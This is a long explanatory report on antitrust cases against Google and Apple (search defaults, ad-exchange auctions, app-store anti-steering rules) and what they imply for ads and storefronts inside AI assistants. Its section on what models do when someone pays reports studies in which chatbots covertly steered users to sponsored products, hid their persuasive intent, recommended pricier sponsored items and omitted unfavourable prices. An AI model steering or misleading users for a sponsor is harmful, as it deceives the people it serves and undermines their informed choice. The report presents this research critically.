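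In July 2026 the European Commission imposed similar requirements through a different process, adopting binding measures that require Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines. AI chatbots with search functions can also benefit, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. A second set of measures aims to give rival AI services the same access to Android's features as Gemini has, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

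Both sides appealed in the United States. In July 2026 the government and the states asked the appeals court in Washington to overturn the part of the ruling that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported. The states argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", in a filing quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, likewise criticizes the courts' reluctance to take away Google's competitive weapons. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs supporting the government.

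Google wants the whole verdict overturned, arguing that it won its contracts by competing on quality, which antitrust law never forbids, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Quality probably explains part of Google's success, since Apple had reasons besides money to prefer it to Bing. But quality doesn't easily explain payments of $26 billion a year, because Google would have little reason to pay its partners that much if they would choose it anyway.

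The exclusivity ban is likely to help most where a phone maker wants to offer several assistants. It may do little where the maker wants only one and sells the place each year to the highest bidder, who will usually be the company with the largest search revenue. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for oral argument as early as 9 December 2026. The two sides still disagree about what the 2025 order requires, and in October Google told the trial court that the enforcers were demanding measures beyond it, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

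## Advertising auctions and ads in AI assistants

In search, Google ran one list on which its competitors needed to appear. In web advertising, it simultaneously ran the software publishers use to sell advertising space, the exchange where that space is sold, and the tools many advertisers use to bid for it.

### How a web page sells an advertising slot

When someone opens an article about weekend trips to Lyon, the browser contacts the publisher's ad server, the software that decides which advertisement fills each space. The ad server offers the space to ad exchanges, which hold auctions. Each exchange sends a description of the space and the reader to advertisers' buying tools. A Lyon hotel, for example, has set its tool to bid for the readers it wants to reach, at the price it is willing to pay. The winner's advertisement appears a fraction of a second after the reader opens the page.

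PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026) gives Google's shares of the first two markets below.

| Role | Google's product | Google's share |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's ad server | DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), now part of Google Ad Manager | 91% |
| Exchange | AdX | 60–70%, according to the European Commission |
| Advertisers' buying tools | Google Ads (formerly AdWords), and DV360 for large advertisers | US judge found no proven monopoly |

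These roles have conflicting interests. A publisher wants a high price, an advertiser wants a low one, and the exchange wants the sale to go through it rather than a competitor because it earns a fee on each sale. AdX kept roughly a fifth of the sale price, according to Rijo (2026), in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*. In 2016 a Google executive, Jonathan Bellack, asked colleagues whether owning all these tools was a problem, and compared it to a big bank owning the New York Stock Exchange.

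Combining the tools also helped small publishers, who could use DFP for free and reach Google's huge pool of advertisers without negotiating with anyone. But a publisher that wanted live bids from AdX had to use DFP, Google's ad server, so leaving it meant losing much of the demand from Google's advertisers. The ad company Teads, which sued Google in August 2026, alleges that about 90 percent of Google Ads spending goes only through AdX.

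### First look and last look

Before about 2014, a typical ad server offered a space to exchanges one at a time, in order of the average price each had paid in the past. Google's ad server, DFP, let Google's exchange, AdX, bid live before any of the others, an arrangement called first look. If a competing exchange had paid $3 per thousand views on average, AdX could take the space for slightly more than $3, even when one of the competitor's advertisers would have paid $6 for that particular reader.

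Publishers responded with header bidding, in which code in their pages collected live bids from several exchanges before the page contacted DFP, and passed the best one to DFP. But DFP then gave that bid to AdX, Google's exchange, as the price to beat. AdX could therefore see the best competing bid and decide whether to top it, an advantage known as last look.

The invented auctions below show what this costs the publisher. All prices are per thousand views, after fees. In a sealed auction, Google's advertiser must guess what the competitor will bid, so it offers less than its maximum but enough to have a good chance of winning.

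| Google's advertiser would pay up to | Competitor bids | Publisher earns, sealed bids | Publisher earns, last look |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.00 | $5.00 | $6.50 (Google wins) | $5.01 (Google wins) |
| $5.50 | $5.00 | $5.00 (competitor wins) | $5.01 (Google wins) |
| $8.00 | $4.00 | $6.50 (Google wins) | $4.01 (Google wins) |

If the first two cases are equally common, the publisher earns an average of $5.75 with sealed bids and $5.01 with last look, about 13 percent less. In the second case, the publisher earns a cent more with last look, and the competing exchange loses a sale it would have won with sealed bids.

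The best argument for last look is that the publisher always gets at least the best competing bid. The publisher loses only in comparison with an auction in which Google's advertisers had to guess the competing bids, and the size of the loss depends on how much more they would have bid. But competitors also adjust. An exchange facing last look wins only when Google's buyers have seen its price and decided that the space is not worth a cent more. It therefore tends to overpay for the space it wins, which gives it a reason to bid less. In the third row, the price to beat has fallen to $4 as a result, and the publisher's income falls with it.

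Knowing the price to beat also let Google adjust its own fee. If an advertiser offered $6 and AdX kept 20 percent, the publisher would receive $4.80 and a competing offer of $5 would win. AdX could cut its fee on that sale to 16.5 percent, pay the publisher $5.01 and win. Google called this dynamic revenue share. Other exchanges could cut their fees too, but they did not know how large a cut they needed to win.

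Google gave up the advantage of last look in 2019, when it moved to an auction in which every winner pays its own bid. At the same time, it introduced unified pricing rules, which stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for Google's buyers than for others. Publishers had used higher minimums to make Google pay more or to give other exchanges a better chance, so the rules removed one of their few defences. Google presented the rules as a simplification.

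Registries for AI agents could recreate last look. A registry that collects other registries' results before adding its own could show its owner the best competing hotel offer, which the owner could then undercut by a euro. The user would save a euro on that booking, but competing hotels would have less reason to offer their lowest price next time.

### The rulings in Virginia and Brussels

On 17 April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, of the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied the two products. She rejected the government's claim about a third market, for advertiser ad networks, and did not find that Google's purchase of DoubleClick had been anticompetitive, so owning the whole chain was not illegal in itself. Google said it had won half the case and would appeal the other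 half.

The Justice Department asked Brinkema to make Google sell AdX within a year, publish the code that makes DFP's final choice among bids, and sell the rest of DFP later if competition had not returned. On 2 September 2026 she rejected all three requests. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes her conclusion that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed". According to PPC Land, her practical objections were that there was no obvious buyer, the market could change before a sale was complete, appeals would delay any relief for years, and small publishers might lose a free service.

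She accepted most of the two sides' proposals for rules on Google's conduct.

| What Google did | What it must do now |
|---|---|
| Used first look and last look | Use neither for display ads on the open web |
| Imposed unified pricing rules | Let publishers set different minimum prices for different bidders |
| Gave AdX's live bids only to publishers on DFP | Send live bids to competing ad servers, and connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, an open-source bidding tool |
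| Favoured AdX with bids from Google Ads | Not steer these bids to its own tools, unless an advertiser's target for returns calls for it |

Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, calls these rules a good first step but lists several gaps. They do not require DV360, the tool for large advertisers, to share data or connect with competitors. Brinkema dropped almost all the provisions against retaliation, and the rules last six years, much less than the government wanted. When Brinkema rejected a sale, she cited AI as a possible threat to this kind of advertising. Montoya notes that Brinkema criticised the government for having no committed buyer, although interested companies had testified that they could not commit before examining the business.

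Google's record gives some support to the case for making it sell its ad exchange. It replaced last look with unified pricing rules, and Montoya argues that it repeatedly found a new tactic when it gave up an old one. If Google no longer owned the exchange, it would have no reason to look for new tactics. But a sale doesn't always remove the motive for bias. After the airlines sold their reservation systems, the new owners wanted to sell preferential display to any airline that would pay. A sale would also have taken much longer than the Virginia rules, which can start to take effect within about a year.

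Both sides had until 2 October to submit a joint draft of the final judgment, after which either could appeal. The Department of Justice (2026) described the outcome as substantial relief and said it was still considering its options. According to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*, this left open an appeal against the refusal to order a sale. The exchanges Teads and Index Exchange are also pursuing damages claims, which can rely on a finding of illegality that the September decision did not change.

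The European Commission had already acted on much the same conduct. On 5 September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its dominant position between 2014 and 2025. It found that DFP had passed AdX the value of the best competing bid, and that Google's buying tools had favoured AdX. The Commission provisionally concluded that only a sale of part of Google's services would end the conflict of interest (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). In November 2025 Google instead offered to follow rules on its conduct, much like those Brinkema later imposed. The competition lawyer Damien Geradin called this offer "entirely useless". Google asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision in January 2026. A year after the fine, the Commission had still not decided whether to order a sale.

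### Why the bias stayed hidden

Publishers could complain about last look because they knew it existed, but they could not measure how much it cost them. A publisher saw what it earned, an advertiser saw what it paid, and a competing exchange saw that it had lost. None of them could see what Google's buyers would have bid without knowing the price in advance. Only Google could see the bids, the fees and the auction rules together, and it could change the rules in its software without telling anyone.

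Google kept some practices secret. Under Project Bernanke, it used data on past bids to adjust its advertisers' offers so that they won more often. The project became public in April 2021 through a badly redacted document that Google had filed in a lawsuit by Texas and other states. Google expected the project to bring in $230 million in revenue in 2013, according to an internal presentation in that case. Index Exchange's complaint describes another secret project, Project Poirot, which began in 2017 and allegedly cut DV360's bids on competing exchanges by as much as 90 percent while sending full bids to AdX.

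Regulators and courts learned of the conduct mainly by using legal powers to demand records. The French competition authority fined Google €220 million in June 2021 after news publishers complained. It found that DFP had passed competing exchanges' prices to AdX, which used them to vary its fee. In the Virginia case, the government relied on emails, internal documents, bid data and employees' testimony. That record was incomplete because Google had let employees' chat messages delete automatically and had labelled routine emails as confidential legal advice. Brinkema wrote that this conduct "may well be sanctionable" but imposed no penalty for it, according to AdExchanger's *Google Is Found Guilty Of Operating An Ad Tech Monopoly*.

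An auditor checking a routing layer for similar bias would need a full log of its auctions, including every winning and losing bid, the time each arrived, the fee and the version of the rules in force. In the invented auctions above, the average prices look normal, but a full log would show Google winning repeatedly by exactly one cent. An auditor can also use the log to replay past auctions under different rules, though this gives only an estimate, since bidders would have behaved differently under those rules. The operator has to keep the log from the start, because nobody can reconstruct it once a dispute begins.

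In the remedies case, the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment* called for opening the auction to inspection by publishing the code that makes the final choice. An expert estimated that this would take 24 months. In a brief after the trial, Google called publication unworkable and offered instead to give publishers data on how the final choice works, and to give an outside monitor access to its data, technology and staff. Brinkema rejected publication and chose a monitor with a technical committee. Published code would have let anyone look for favouritism, but it would not by itself have exposed a scheme like Bernanke, which depended on data as much as on rules. A monitor can examine both, but publishers have to trust the monitor.

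Jason Kint, who heads the publishers' trade group Digital Content Next, argues that data from the auctions was worth more to Google than the advertising revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Digital Content Next says Google must now deliver ad tech fixes*). If he is right, a rule that makes an operator share its logs with competitors also takes away part of what it gained from the bias.

### Advertising reaches the assistants

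OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers in March 2026, according to PPC Land, so about one user in 18 was paying. Serving users is also becoming more expensive. The same report cites an estimate by the consultancy EY that an agent's multi-step task cost $1.20 on average in 2026, against 4 cents for a single answer in 2023. Advertising is an obvious way to cover the cost of serving users who don't subscribe.

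OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT in the United States, and in February it began showing them to adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. Labelled ads appear below the answer when the conversation suggests a relevant product. OpenAI promised that advertisers would not influence answers or see users' conversations, that it would show no ads near sensitive subjects such as health and politics, and that users could turn off personalisation. In March, OpenAI said that the trial had passed $100 million in annualised revenue.

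OpenAI's promise to keep answers independent of advertising is clear, but outsiders have no good way to check it. Advertisers can affect what ChatGPT tells people without influencing any particular answer. For example, OpenAI could train future models to ask more questions about holidays because those conversations sell more ads, and each answer would still look independent. Nothing public suggests that it does this, though OpenAI has already let its own payment feature affect ChatGPT's unpaid ranking of merchants.

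In late 2024 Perplexity, an AI search company, began testing ads in the form of sponsored follow-up questions, which appeared beside an answer. Perplexity's own model answered these questions. The company abandoned the tests in early 2026 because it feared losing users' trust.

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would stay ad-free. It ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, answers that advertisers influence, and product placements that users have not asked for. Because Anthropic makes its money from subscriptions and business customers, it gives up less revenue than a company with a large free audience would. It said it might change the policy and would explain its reasons if it did. Anthropic still wants Claude to make purchases and bookings when users ask for them.

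Google, which already had advertisers and an auction, has shown ads in AI Overviews since 2024 and began testing them in AI Mode in 2025. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, so an assistant can serve advertisers without showing ads itself.

### Auctions for a place in the answer

Because an AI-written answer lacks the fixed advertising slots of a search results page, researchers have proposed several ways to place and price ads in it. The proposals differ mainly in how closely they mix the ad with the answer.

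*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu et al., 2026) describes a system in which the model writes its answer first, and an auction then determines which advertisements to insert and where. Advertisers bid on broad subjects, such as city hotels, so they don't need to see the conversation. Another AI model scores how well each advertisement fits the surrounding text. Its scores agreed fairly well with human ratings, with a correlation of about 0.66, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

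*Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (2025), by Balseiro and colleagues at Google, studies how to fill several ad slots in one answer. The value of a slot in a written answer depends on the topic of the surrounding text, whereas classic auctions assume that a good slot is good for every advertisement.

| Invented chance of a click | After the paragraph on where to stay | After the paragraph on transport |
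|---|---|---|
| Hotel advertisement | 5% | 1% |
| Rail pass advertisement | 4% | 3% |

Both advertisers bid $2 per click. With the hotel in the first place and the rail pass in the second, the operator earns an average of 2 × (0.05 + 0.03) = 16 cents per answer. Swapping them reduces this to 2 × (0.01 + 0.04) = 10 cents. The operator therefore has to find the best overall match between advertisements and places. The user also gets more relevant advertisements, at least when the click estimates are accurate.

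A third design lets the advertisement shape what the model writes. In *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), Hajiaghayi and colleagues draw an advertiser at random for each section of the answer, and the model works that advertiser's product into the text. The chance of being drawn is the advertiser's bid times its relevance, divided by the total for all advertisers. Suppose one hotel bids $4 with a relevance of 0.2 and another bids $1 with a relevance of 0.9. Bid times relevance is 0.8 for the first and 0.9 for the second, so the less relevant hotel is drawn 47 percent of the time, or 64 percent if it doubles its bid.

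*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2024), by Dütting and colleagues, goes furthest, because it runs the auction on each word of the text. Each advertiser's model assigns probabilities to the next word, and the auction averages them, weighted by the bids. If a hotel that bids $3 has a model that gives the word "central" a probability of 0.8, and a hotel that bids $1 has one that gives it 0.2, the word appears with probability (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) ÷ 4 = 0.65.

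Under the first two designs, an operator can label each advertisement, and an auditor can remove it and read the rest. The last design has no separate advertisement to label. OpenAI's rules would forbid that design in ChatGPT, and no large assistant is known to use it.

### What models do when someone pays

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured how well a model can sell in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). They asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

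When the search engine placed sponsored books more prominently, people chose one 22.4 percent of the time, hardly more than the 20 percent expected by chance. When the chatbot tried to persuade them, the figure was 61.2 percent. Most people did not notice the steering, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce it. When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, fewer than one person in ten detected it. A free e-book is a low-stakes choice, and people may resist more when they are paying for a hotel. But the result weakens the case for disclosure as a remedy, and it is consistent with the search experiments in which much of the effect remained despite a warning about bias.

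Users may prefer advertising that they do not recognise. Tang and colleagues gave 179 people a chatbot with no advertisements, unlabelled ones or labelled ones (*Ads that Talk Back*, 2025). Participants struggled to spot the advertisements and rated the unlabelled answers higher, but found the practice manipulative once they learned about it. An operator that tracks only satisfaction scores would therefore miss this objection.

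Those two studies looked at people, while *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), by Wu and colleagues, tested how models behave when their operator's commercial interest conflicts with the user's. Most models put the company ahead of the user in several situations. In 83 percent of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much. GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase to bring up a sponsored option in 94 percent of cases, and Qwen 3 Next left out prices unfavorable to the sponsored product in 24 percent. The models' behavior also varied with how much they reasoned and how wealthy the user seemed.

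The three percentages are conspicuous cases, each from a different model and test, so they do not give a general rate. The models were also responding to an incentive the researchers set up, and OpenAI says that its own ads do not work this way. The experiments show that an operator could get this behaviour with a few lines of instructions and no retraining. This differs from the biased tool choices measured by other researchers, where no one had asked the models to favour anyone. The evidence that an operator asked for the bias is in a prompt that users never see.

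### When an agent receives the ad

Advertisers usually pay to catch people's attention, and software has no attention in that sense. From February 2027, Google's publisher tools will count a display advertisement as shown only once it starts to appear on the user's device. Under this rule, an agent that reads only a page's text would probably not trigger a count, but one that operates a browser might. A hotel could then pay for a thousand views by software that does not look at its photographs.

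Advertisers will probably care less about views and more about being chosen. They would mainly be buying a better position on the page, and in the shopping experiments the benefit of a better position far outweighed the small penalty for a "Sponsored" label. Users also won't know about that label unless the assistant mentions it.

An independent agent could protect its user from advertising better than most people protect themselves. It can ignore pictures, read every page of results and compare total prices, and it has no reason to click on ads. Whether it protects the user depends largely on who runs it. A company that both sells ads and runs the agent can take advertisers' money and make the user's choice without showing an ad.

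Such a company would be in a stronger position than Google was. OpenAI runs both the page where ChatGPT's advertisements appear and the system that chooses them. There is no outside publisher to underpay, which removes that part of the harm in the Google case. But in that case, publishers and competing exchanges noticed the problem, complained and supplied evidence. With an assistant, the only outsiders left are advertisers and users. An advertiser can see that its sales have fallen, but it can't see the conversations in which the assistant recommended someone else.

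## App stores and the storefronts inside AI assistants

An assistant's owner can earn money from what its users buy by selling advertising or by running a storefront, among other ways. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both contain storefronts where people can use other companies' services, and sometimes pay for products, without leaving the conversation. The closest precedent is the phone app store. Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, has fought Apple and Google in court since 2020 over how they run their app stores.

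### What an app store controls

Suppose a developer sells a $10 audio guide to Lyon through an iPhone app. Apple reviews the app before anyone can download it, and Apple's ranking affects who finds it. Under the rules that applied when Epic sued, the developer had to sell the guide through Apple's payment system, In-App Purchase, because it is a digital product. Apple collected the $10, kept up to 30 percent and passed on the rest. The app could not tell users that the guide cost $8 on the developer's website.

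Lawyers call that last restriction an anti-steering rule. The name is confusing because the "steering" it forbids usually helps customers by pointing them to a lower price. Apple also once barred developers from using email addresses collected in an app to tell customers about other ways to pay.

The anti-steering rule keeps customers from avoiding the commission, and app stores can enforce the rule by removing apps. When Epic added its own payment option to *Fortnite* in August 2020, Apple and Google removed the game the same day, and Epic sued them.

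In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to hear its case, Apple argues that its commission pays for the iPhone, the developer tools and the store, all of which it built. A developer pays $99 to register and owes a commission only when it sells an app or something digital inside one. This keeps the cost of entry low for small and free apps, and Apple earns more when developers do. Store owners also argue that app review protects users from malware and fraud, and that a single payment system gives users one place to cancel subscriptions or ask for refunds.

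Developers reply that they cannot bargain over the rate because they have almost no other way to reach iPhone users, and that customers who never hear of a lower price put no pressure on Apple to reduce the rate. Apple's treatment of physical goods supports their argument. It takes no commission on these goods, although their sellers use the same tools and reach the same users, and it doesn't make those sellers warn customers before they pay through an outside system. Security is therefore a good reason for Apple to review apps, but a weaker reason for it to control payments.

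In 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's antitrust claims and let Apple keep requiring its own payment system for digital purchases inside apps. But she found that Apple's anti-steering rule broke California's unfair competition law by preventing users from making an informed choice. She ordered Apple to stop prohibiting buttons, links and "other calls to action" that lead to other ways to pay.

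### A commission on leaving

The order took effect in January 2024. To comply, Apple had considered either charging nothing and tightly restricting the links, or charging 27 percent and lifting most restrictions. It chose to charge 27 percent and impose the tight restrictions.

Judge Smith (2025), writing for the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc*, described how Apple set its commission on purchases made through links to websites. Apple subtracted 3 percent for payment processing from its usual 30 percent, although it knew that processing would cost developers more. It also studied "breakage", the share of customers who give up when a purchase moves to a website, and calculated how much breakage would make links unprofitable.

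The restrictions increased breakage. A "button" had to match the background of the page, which made its outline invisible. Developers had to choose from five set phrases for the link's text. They could not put the link on a page where customers were buying through Apple, or use it to log customers in automatically. Customers who tapped the link saw a full-screen warning that they were going to an "external website", a phrase Apple employees chose because it "sounds scary".

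The table shows the arithmetic for a $10 purchase with a hypothetical payment cost of 5 percent, assuming that a customer who gives up buys nothing. Apple proposed the three middle rates in August 2026.

| Commission on links | Developer keeps through Apple | Developer keeps through the link | Customers it can lose before the link pays less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% (2024 rate, standard apps) | $7.00 | $6.80 | None |
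| 15% (proposed, standard apps) | $7.00 | $8.00 | 12.5% |
| 10% (proposed, video and news partner programmes) | $8.50 | $8.50 | None |
| 5% (proposed, small businesses) | $8.50 | $9.00 | 5.6% |
| 0% (current, standard apps) | $7.00 | $9.50 | 26.3% |

With a 27 percent fee, a developer earns less through the link than through Apple's own payment system, even if every customer completes the purchase. Judge Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that any developer had used the links and paid the fee.

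On 30 April 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt of court and banned it from charging any commission on purchases made through links that lead outside an app. "This is an injunction, not a negotiation," she wrote, as quoted by the law firm FKKS. She found that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had sided with his finance team over Phil Schiller, a senior executive who had urged compliance, according to 9to5Mac. She also found that the consultants' report Apple cited to justify its 27 percent commission was a sham, because Apple had chosen the rate six months before the report's date. She referred the company to prosecutors for a possible criminal investigation.

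The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding against Apple in December 2025. Judge Smith compared Apple's commission to Maryland's attempt to tax the national bank two centuries ago, which the Supreme Court struck down because a high enough tax can destroy what it taxes. But the court thought a permanent ban on all commissions went too far. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, Apple may recover only the costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to coordinate the move to an outside site.

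The court also ruled that Apple must let developers show their links in at least the same fonts, sizes, numbers and places as its own purchase buttons, but may stop them from making the links more prominent than those buttons.

For now Apple charges nothing on linked purchases in the United States. Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) reports that Epic thinks Apple's own figures justify a rate of zero. The trial court has not set a rate, because the two companies are still arguing over which documents Apple must hand over.

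The Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal on 11 January 2027. The only question is whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for violating the spirit of an order whose text did not cover the conduct. Apple argues that fairness requires explicit notice of what an order forbids, and that the 2021 order had no rule on commissions. Epic Games (2026) answers that Apple broke the text itself. The Ninth Circuit's decision gives this some support, because the judges relied on a dictionary in which "prohibit" can mean "severely hinder". Levytam (2026) reports in *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* that 32 states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft support Epic.

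Apple's complaint about notice has some force, because the Ninth Circuit accepts that some commissions are lawful and has not said at what rate one becomes prohibitive. But Apple deliberately added friction after working out how much would stop developers from using the links.

### The European fine

The Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to let developers, free of charge, tell customers about offers elsewhere and make contracts with those customers. It also requires them to allow rival app stores and payment systems, and to give businesses access to their app stores on fair and non-discriminatory terms. A separate article forbids gatekeepers from getting around these duties by contractual or technical means.

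In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for breaching the anti-steering duty. The Commission had accepted that Apple could charge for bringing a developer a new customer, but thought Apple's fees went beyond this and its restrictions on links were too tight.

Apple relaxed its limits on links in June 2025 and appealed against the fine in July. It also replaced its fee on links with several smaller ones. Developers who used links would pay 2 percent for new customers, 5 to 13 percent for the store's services and 5 percent for Apple's technology, or as much as 20 percent in all. Those who chose the cheapest level of service gave up features such as automatic updates. Separate fees are easier to examine than a flat 30 percent, and some of them pay for real services. But if a regulator rejects one fee, Apple may collect much of the same money through another, and the regulator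 has to challenge each fee separately.

### Rival stores inside Google Play

Google lost more heavily in court than Apple, although Android phones have always allowed other app stores. In December 2023 a jury unanimously found that Google held an illegal monopoly. Google had discouraged phone makers from promoting or installing rival stores, and had tried to hide this. As in the Google Shopping case, a company that let rivals in on worse terms was easier to challenge than one that kept its system closed.

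In October 2024 Judge James Donato ordered Google to carry rival app stores inside Google Play and give them access to its full catalogue of apps. Without that access, a new store struggles to attract users because it has few apps, and struggles to attract developers because it has few users. Google and Epic later proposed a milder settlement. The economist Nancy Rose told the court that it was unlikely to help rivals overcome this disadvantage in time (quoted in Tsai 2026, *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores*). The companies withdrew the settlement in July 2026.

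Google began carrying rival app stores in the United States on 22 July. Those stores automatically get access to Google's American listings, except for apps whose developers opt out (Siddiqui, 2026, *Android's biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week*). This default helps small rivals, which would otherwise have to persuade developers one by one.

But the new stores were hard to find. At a hearing on 13 August, Epic's lawyer searched Google Play for "store for apps" and got only physical shops. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install* that Judge Donato told Google to make the search work for every variation that was "even only 70 percent properly phrased". Donato also objected that users had to tap "View" before they could see the "Install" button, which ordinary apps show at once. He gave Google a week to fix these problems.

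### Obeying an order without changing the result

Apple allowed links that no developer wanted to use, and Google listed stores that few people would find, so neither company had to refuse anything. A rule that bans one obstacle leaves the platform's owner free to add others, and several small obstacles can add up to a large one. Similarly, rivals could enter Google's shopping box through an auction but got almost no visitors from it.

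The best evidence against Apple was that almost nobody used the links, together with internal documents that showed why. If the court had read only Apple's new policy, it would have found that developers were allowed to link. Regulators of AI assistants should therefore count how often users reach outside services, as well as read the assistants' terms.

Gonzalez Rogers wrote a short, general order and punished Apple for evading it, and the Supreme Court is now reviewing her power to do that. Donato instead kept supervising Google. He asked for monthly reports on the three-year order, as Law360's *'No Time To Waste' On Google Antitrust Reports, Judge Says* reported, and added specific instructions when a demonstration in court revealed a problem. His method does not depend on a finding of bad faith, and it produced a correction within weeks. But it takes much more of a judge's time and needs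 an opponent like Epic with the money to keep testing the product. If Apple wins in 2027, American courts will probably have to rely more on Donato's approach.

### How assistants let sellers in

OpenAI controls ChatGPT's app directory much as Apple controls its App Store. But ChatGPT's apps use MCP, so developers can offer much the same service through another assistant, whereas moving an iPhone app to Android usually takes considerable work.

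OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a protocol for shopping, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), in September 2025, together with Instant Checkout. A merchant applies to join a programme, submits its product catalogue and builds the software connections. The protocol has an open licence, so others can use it, but OpenAI decides who sells in ChatGPT.

Google launched its Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026 with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. Merchants can use it without applying, by publishing a file at a standard address on their own websites that lists what an agent can do there and which payment methods they accept. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) illustrates the benefit with fifty assistants and fifty shops. Connecting each assistant to each shop separately would take 2,500 connections. A common protocol requires only one file per shop and one piece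 of software per assistant, or a hundred in total.

In Google's demonstration, an agent reads a flower shop's file and learns that the shop supports checkout, discounts and delivery. The agent identifies itself, and the two sides use only the features they share. The agent opens a checkout for a $35 bouquet and applies a discount code that lowers the price to $31.50. A payment company that the shop accepts handles the money, and the shop remains the legal seller. The agent must check that whoever defines a feature controls the matching domain name. This rule has the same limits as Agentic Resource Discovery's identity check.

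The protocol is open to everyone, but publishing the file does not put a shop in Google's storefront, where most shoppers would come across the protocol. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Merchant Center UCP Integration Hub*, reports that American merchants can join through Merchant Center, where shops manage their Google listings. But Google must select merchants before they can use the checkout options, according to Rijo (2026), in *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub*.

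| | Apple's App Store | OpenAI's checkout (ACP) | Google's checkout (UCP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits sellers | Apple, after review | OpenAI, after an application | Google, from shops that use the protocol |
| Who ranks them | Apple | OpenAI | Google |
| Fee | Usually 15–30% on digital goods, none on physical goods | A fee from the merchant | None to use the protocol; Google sells ads in the same places |
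| Who sees the customer | Apple handles payment, refunds and subscriptions | OpenAI sees the conversation, the merchant gets the order | Google sees the search and the basket, the merchant gets the order |

OpenAI's fee applied to ordinary shop goods, on which Apple has never charged commission. An assistant's owner could therefore collect fees on a much larger part of the economy than app stores do, although shops have more alternatives than app developers because they can still sell through their own websites.

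A technical council governs UCP. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined it in April 2026, bringing the number of filled seats to ten of a possible sixteen. Amazon has a say in the protocol although it keeps outside agents off its own site. Several competitors on the council can stop Google from rewriting the protocol to suit itself. Council members Etsy and Shopify serve small sellers, but no consumer group or association of shops has a seat. The council has no obvious power over which sellers Google selects or how Gemini ranks them. PPC Land reports that the French competition authority has recommended that companies develop such standards openly, so that no dominant firm controls them.

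Some shops enter these storefronts without deciding to. Shopify, whose software runs many online stores, has a default setting that shared eligible stores' products with Meta on the day Meta's shopping channel launched, according to Manic (2026), in *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel*. Automatic enrolment gives small shops a presence they might never have arranged themselves, but it also means that an intermediary chooses their sales channels.

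### Who keeps the customer

In October 2026 Google began offering American users a Universal Cart in Search and Gemini that can hold products from several shops. *Google's Universal Cart Is Live* (Southern, 2026) explains that the shopper either pays inside the cart or moves to the shop's own site. When a shopper fills a basket on a shop's own site and leaves without buying, the shop can often follow up with advertisements. MediaPost's *Google Unveils 'Universal' Cart, Turns Web Into Marketplace* (2026) predicts that the cart will change where data on abandoned baskets is held and how advertisers target people. Google would presumably know what a shopper left in the cart, but the shop might not.

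Large retailers have tried to keep their direct relationship with customers. When a shopper picks a Walmart product in Gemini, Walmart's agent, Sparky, takes over the basket. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) contrasts this with the shopping channel QVC, which lets agents complete purchases, and the fashion group Tapestry, which sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents out of its own checkout. Few small shops could build an agent like Sparky, but they can use the cart transfer that Google began to offer in September, which at least brings customers to their site to pay.

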